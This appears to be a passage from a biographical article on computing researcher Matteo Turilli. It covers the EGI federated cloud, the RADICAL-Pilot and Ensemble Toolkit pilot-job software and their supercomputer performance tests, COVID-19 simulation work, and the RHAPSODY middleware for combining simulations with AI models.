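Sipos, Turilli and colleagues (2013) announced in *A European Federated Cloud* that EGI planned to close the task force in May 2013 and then turn the test bed into a regular service. The task force evidently lasted longer, since Wallom was chairing it in September. By then it had 23 providers, ten of them in production. In November, Wallom (2013) said in *The EGI Federated Cloud* that the federation connected national cloud services in three countries and smaller clouds elsewhere.

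EGI had far larger ambitions, and in June 2013 its council discussed a federated cloud of ten million processor cores by 2020. *Declarative Modeling for Building a Cloud Federation and Cloud Applications* (2017) still listed EGI's cloud among services at a "prototype or experimental level" with few users and limited resources. That paper presents a different federation, the GARR Cloud, so its authors had some reason to stress EGI's limits.

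The common services lasted better than the common interfaces. According to the 2017 paper, EGI's cloud "originally relied" on OCCI and CDMI, which suggests that these interfaces had lost their central role by then. *Scientific Data Spaces*, about a later EGI project, describes a federation of OpenStack clouds with a single login, a shared catalogue of images and joint accounting. Providers that all used OpenStack had much less need for a neutral interface between them. The catalogue and the accounting continue functions that the test bed already had under Turilli.

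EGI still offers cloud computing as one of several services for over 160,000 researchers. Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues (2026) say in *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* that EGI introduced it in 2012, when Turilli's task force was running the test bed. They also report that EGI has no sustainable business model for computing across national borders.

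## Software for supercomputers, 2013 to the present

At Rutgers, Turilli joined RADICAL, Shantenu Jha's laboratory. Jha told Rutgers University that the group provides tools for people who design drugs, for example, but does not design drugs itself. Turilli's projects there included AIMES, which combined different supercomputers and grids into a single resource and followed naturally from his Oxford work on joining clouds.

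### Large machines and small tasks

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node has many processor cores that can work at the same time. Researchers submit jobs to a queue, and the machine's scheduler starts each job when enough nodes are free. Computing centres traditionally set up the queue and scheduler for single, very large jobs.

Many studies run a set of modest simulations, called an ensemble, and combine the results, because a single simulation may not benefit from using a whole supercomputer. In *Design and Performance Characterization of RADICAL-Pilot on Titan*, Merzky, Turilli and colleagues (2018) give the example of simulating a small protein with a program called Gromacs. Each core added beyond eight helped less, and the simulation performed best on 32 of the roughly 300,000 cores in Titan, the supercomputer they used.

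Queueing each task separately is slow. In *Harnessing the Power of Many*, Balasubramanian, Turilli and colleagues (2017) explain that it also wastes capacity, because users usually have to request at least one whole node per task, often for at least an hour, even if the task needs less.

### How a pilot job works

A pilot job reserves part of the machine first and decides what to run there afterwards:

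1. The researcher describes the tasks, and says how many cores the pilot needs and for how long.
2. The pilot system submits the pilot as an ordinary job, which waits in the queue like any other.
3. When the pilot starts, it launches a program called an agent on the nodes it has obtained.
4. The agent collects the tasks and assigns them to free cores.
5. When a task finishes, the agent gives its cores to the next one, which doesn't have to queue.
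6. When no tasks are left, the pilot ends and releases the nodes.

Suppose a chemist runs a set of simulations for 30 minutes, uses the results to choose the next set, and does this ten times. If each set waits four hours in the queue, the study takes 45 hours, 40 of them spent waiting. A pilot waits only once, so even if its longer request waits eight hours, the study takes 13 hours.

A pilot saves less time if the tasks do not depend on each other, because the chemist can submit them all at once and the waits overlap. A pilot can also waste cores, because it holds all of them until the last task finishes, even those that are idle.

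### The argument of the 2018 survey

Programmers had used placeholder jobs since the 1990s. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Pilot-Job Systems* (2015), Turilli, Santcroos and Jha argued that the field had produced many such programs without agreeing on what they were. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Turilli wrote it. A journal published it in 2018 as *A Comprehensive Perspective on Pilot-Jobs*.

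Turilli and his co-authors take their best evidence from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Between about 2001 and 2006, programmers developed five major pilot systems, mostly for its experiments. The systems did very similar work on almost the same computers. The researchers partly blame the way universities develop software, with each project building what it needs at the time.

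"A Comprehensive Perspective on Pilot-Job Systems" proposes that every pilot system has three parts. One obtains the pilots, another sends tasks to them, and the third runs the tasks. The defining feature is that the pilot system, rather than the machine's scheduler, decides where each task runs. The paper also distinguishes two ways of assigning tasks. Early binding assigns a task to a pilot that is still waiting, so a user can prepare the pilot for particular tasks. Late binding assigns it to a pilot that is already running, which keeps the cores busy.

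This definition does not limit pilots to the short, single-core tasks that most early systems ran. The placeholder can also be a virtual machine on a cloud instead of a job. The authors conclude that pilots are a general way of running many tasks, and that developers could share interfaces and stop rebuilding the same functions.

They tested the definition on seven systems (six in the published version), and all of them fitted. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they had chosen programs already known as pilot systems, and one of the seven was their own. The case for shared terms and interfaces is stronger because it is based on duplication that had already happened.

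### RADICAL-Pilot and the Ensemble Toolkit

RADICAL-Pilot, the group's own pilot system, is a set of Python modules first released in 2013. It replaced BigJob, an earlier RADICAL program. A companion program, RADICAL-SAGA, translates RADICAL-Pilot's requests for each machine's queueing software, much as the FleSSR broker did for clouds. Computing centres don't have to install any special services for RADICAL-Pilot.

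RADICAL-Pilot assumes that every task it receives is ready to run. It has no way to express that an analysis must wait for a simulation, so the researcher has to program that separately. The Ensemble Toolkit (EnTK) adds this with three concepts:

- A **task** is a program with its input data and software requirements.
- A **stage** is a set of tasks that can run at the same time.
- A **pipeline** is a list of stages that run in order. Several pipelines can run side by side.

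EnTK passes each stage to RADICAL-Pilot when the previous one is complete. If a task fails, EnTK can resubmit it without repeating the tasks that have finished.

One of its first uses was in seismology. Researchers at Princeton work out the structure of the Earth's interior by simulating earthquakes, comparing the results with real recordings, and adjusting their model to reduce the difference. With data from about 1,000 earthquakes, the simulations for each round of adjustment took 10 million core-hours. The researchers wanted to use 6,000, which would have been hard to manage without more automation.

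*RADICAL-Cybertools* (Balasubramanian, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's division of labour. Turilli was lead architect of EnTK and co-architect of RADICAL-Pilot, and wrote the paper. Andre Merzky was lead developer and architect of RADICAL-Pilot, and Vivek Balasubramanian was lead developer of EnTK. Turilli seems to have worked more on design than on programming. He is not an author of the first paper on EnTK, *Ensemble Toolkit* (Balasubramanian, Treikalis and colleagues, 2016), so he probably joined the project after it began.

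The title "research software engineer" on Turilli's RADICAL page belongs to Aymen Alsaadi, a student he advised. Turilli's profiles at Rutgers and IE University do not list that title for him.

At most two developers worked on the tools at a time, and by 2019 RADICAL-Pilot had supported about two dozen projects and 100 direct users. Some of those projects were very large, and in 2017 the software supported more than 100 million core-hours of computing.

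### Tests on Titan, Summit and Frontera

The Titan tests replaced the protein simulation with a stand-in that took 828 seconds on 32 cores. In the first experiment, the pilot had enough cores to run every task at once, so the whole set would ideally have taken 828 seconds too.

The simulations alone would take about 14 minutes. Runs with up to 128 tasks on 4,096 cores took 11% longer than that. A run with 4,096 tasks on 131,072 cores took 160% longer, or about 36 minutes, so the cores spent less than 40% of their time on the simulations.

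In the second experiment, 16,384 tasks ran in turns on fewer cores. This was more efficient because new tasks started as old ones finished. The total time was about 5% above the ideal on 16,384 cores and 15% above on 65,536.

Merzky and colleagues found two main causes of delay. RADICAL-Pilot's scheduler searched for free cores one task at a time, and the separate program that launched the tasks was slow to report that they had finished. A special scheduler of about 30 lines of code raised the rate from 7 tasks a second to 70, but it worked only if all the tasks were the same.

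In *Design and Performance Characterization of RADICAL-Pilot on Leadership-class Platforms*, Merzky, Turilli and colleagues (2021) later tested an improved version of RADICAL-Pilot on two larger machines, Summit and Frontera. The tasks on Summit varied in size, length and the type of processor they used, while those on Frontera were short calculations that each needed one core.

| Machine | Tasks | Cores | Overhead | Resource use |
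|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 3,098 | 43,008 | 61 seconds | 77% |
| Summit | 24,784 | 43,008 | 115 seconds | 76% |
| Summit | 12,276 | 172,074 | 131 seconds | 41% |
| Summit | 24,552 | 172,074 | 251 seconds | 38% |
| Frontera | 126,471,524 | 392,000 | Under 300 seconds to start | 90% |

"Overhead" here means only the time RADICAL-Pilot itself used. In runs that used most of Summit, the larger loss came from the launching program, because the shared file system could not supply its files fast enough. In one run, 1,148 tasks also failed.

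The paper attributes these limits to other people's software, which seems right, but scientists lose the computing time either way. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because the test tasks lasted at most 15 minutes and real ones often run for hours. For work on this scale, the paper recommends using four separate pilots instead of one.

The Frontera run did better because the group divided the machine among 70 coordinating programs, each with 99 workers, and because the workers ran the calculations as Python functions instead of launching a new program for each one. The result does not show that RADICAL-Pilot had solved the problem it had on Summit.

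None of these tests compares RADICAL-Pilot with a rival system. Merzky and colleagues say a fair comparison was close to impossible because the field had no common benchmark.

### COVID-19 research

Turilli and 28 others co-authored the study that won the 2020 Gordon Bell Special Prize for COVID-19 research, a supercomputing award from the Association for Computing Machinery. Rommie Amaro of the University of California San Diego and Arvind Ramanathan of Argonne National Laboratory led the team, according to OLCF's *Distinct ACM Gordon Bell Prizes Awarded to Two Teams* (2020).

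In *AI-driven multiscale simulations illuminate mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 spike dynamics* (2021), Casalino, Dommer and colleagues simulated the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to human cells. Laboratory methods can capture the protein's shape at particular moments but do not clearly show how it moves. The team built models that simulate the movement of every atom. These ranged from the head of a single spike to the virus's whole outer envelope, with 24 spikes and 305 million atoms.

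The spike has to open before it can attach to a cell, but it opens too rarely for an ordinary simulation to catch. The team therefore ran many short simulations in parallel. They copied those that reached unusual shapes and merged those that repeated common ones, tracking each one's probability. The first set ran for almost 27 days on 100 graphics processors (GPUs) and showed the spike opening. A second, independent set also showed it opening.

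They also found that two of the sugars that hide the spike from the immune system help to control its opening. They used AI to pick promising shapes from one group of simulations as starting points for new simulations.

It is unclear what Turilli and the RADICAL software contributed to this study. The simulations of the spike opening used a different program, WESTPA, to manage their many parts.

The group's part in another COVID-19 project is better documented. The US Department of Energy's National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory searched for drugs against the virus, and RADICAL-Pilot ran much of the computing. Merzky and colleagues estimate that this computing used at least 10 million node-hours. The Frontera test, one stage of the search, calculated how well about 126 million molecules would fit one of the virus's proteins. This step narrows down the candidates but cannot show that a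 drug works.

The biotechnology laboratory's team, including Turilli, received the Secretary of Energy Achievement Award for its work on COVID-19 treatments, according to IE University.

### Brookhaven and IE University

Turilli was an engineer at Brookhaven National Laboratory from 2021 to 2024. His duties there are not documented, but he probably continued the same line of work. Jha also had a post at Brookhaven, and researchers there still write papers with both men.

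Since moving to Spain, he has worked on combining supercomputing with machine learning, which IE University lists among his research interests. He has also kept a connection with Rutgers. The paper *RHAPSODY* (Alsaadi, Hooten and colleagues, December 2025) lists him at both universities.

### RHAPSODY: simulations, AI models and agents together

RHAPSODY is middleware for studies that combine simulations with AI. In one of its intended uses, protein design, an AI agent reads the results of a simulation, then chooses and starts the next one. The agent relies on a language model that has to stay available while simulations start and stop. Older systems usually handle only part of this workload.

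RHAPSODY runs AI models and other tasks within one allocation, the share of a supercomputer that a single job obtains. It leaves most of the work to existing programs, such as Dragon, which launches tasks across many nodes, and vLLM, which runs language models. A researcher describes the tasks, the available processors and any preferences. RHAPSODY then assigns each task a place to run, starts the AI models, gives other tasks the details needed to reach them, and shuts the models down at the end. It keeps more tasks ready than the machine can run at once, so it can fill free processors immediately.

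Alsaadi and colleagues tested these abilities separately:

- **Speed.** RHAPSODY handled more than 10,000 empty tasks a second, at a cost of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds each. The rate stopped rising beyond eight nodes.
- **Variety.** On the supercomputer Frontier, up to 11 types of task ran at once on 256 nodes, and about 22 on 1,024 nodes.
- **Language models.** Going from one node to eight raised output from 42,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second to 350,000. The GPUs were busy 90–95% of the time.
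- **Data exchange.** Simulations and AI models passed data to each other through memory on up to 512 nodes. RHAPSODY and the workflow software accounted for less than 5% of the running time.
- **Agents.** Tasks started soon after the agents requested them, even when many requests came at once.

These results show that RHAPSODY itself adds little delay. They don't yet show that it makes research faster, because most tests used stand-ins for the simulations and agents, and the agent test used only four nodes. According to the paper, RHAPSODY would soon run on the American Science Cloud, a US Department of Energy platform for scientific AI.

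### What remained of the ethics

A Rutgers University page lists computer ethics among Turilli's interests. It also describes AIMES as his current project, so the page probably dates from his early years at Rutgers. His RADICAL page does not mention ethics.

On 27 February 2026, IE University's repository added a free copy of "Ethical protocols design", the paper in which Turilli set out his method for building ethical principles into software. Universities routinely collect their staff's older publications, so this is little evidence of renewed interest.

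It is unclear whether he has published on ethics or spoken publicly about AI safety since 2012. His university profiles mention neither, but they cover only part of his work.
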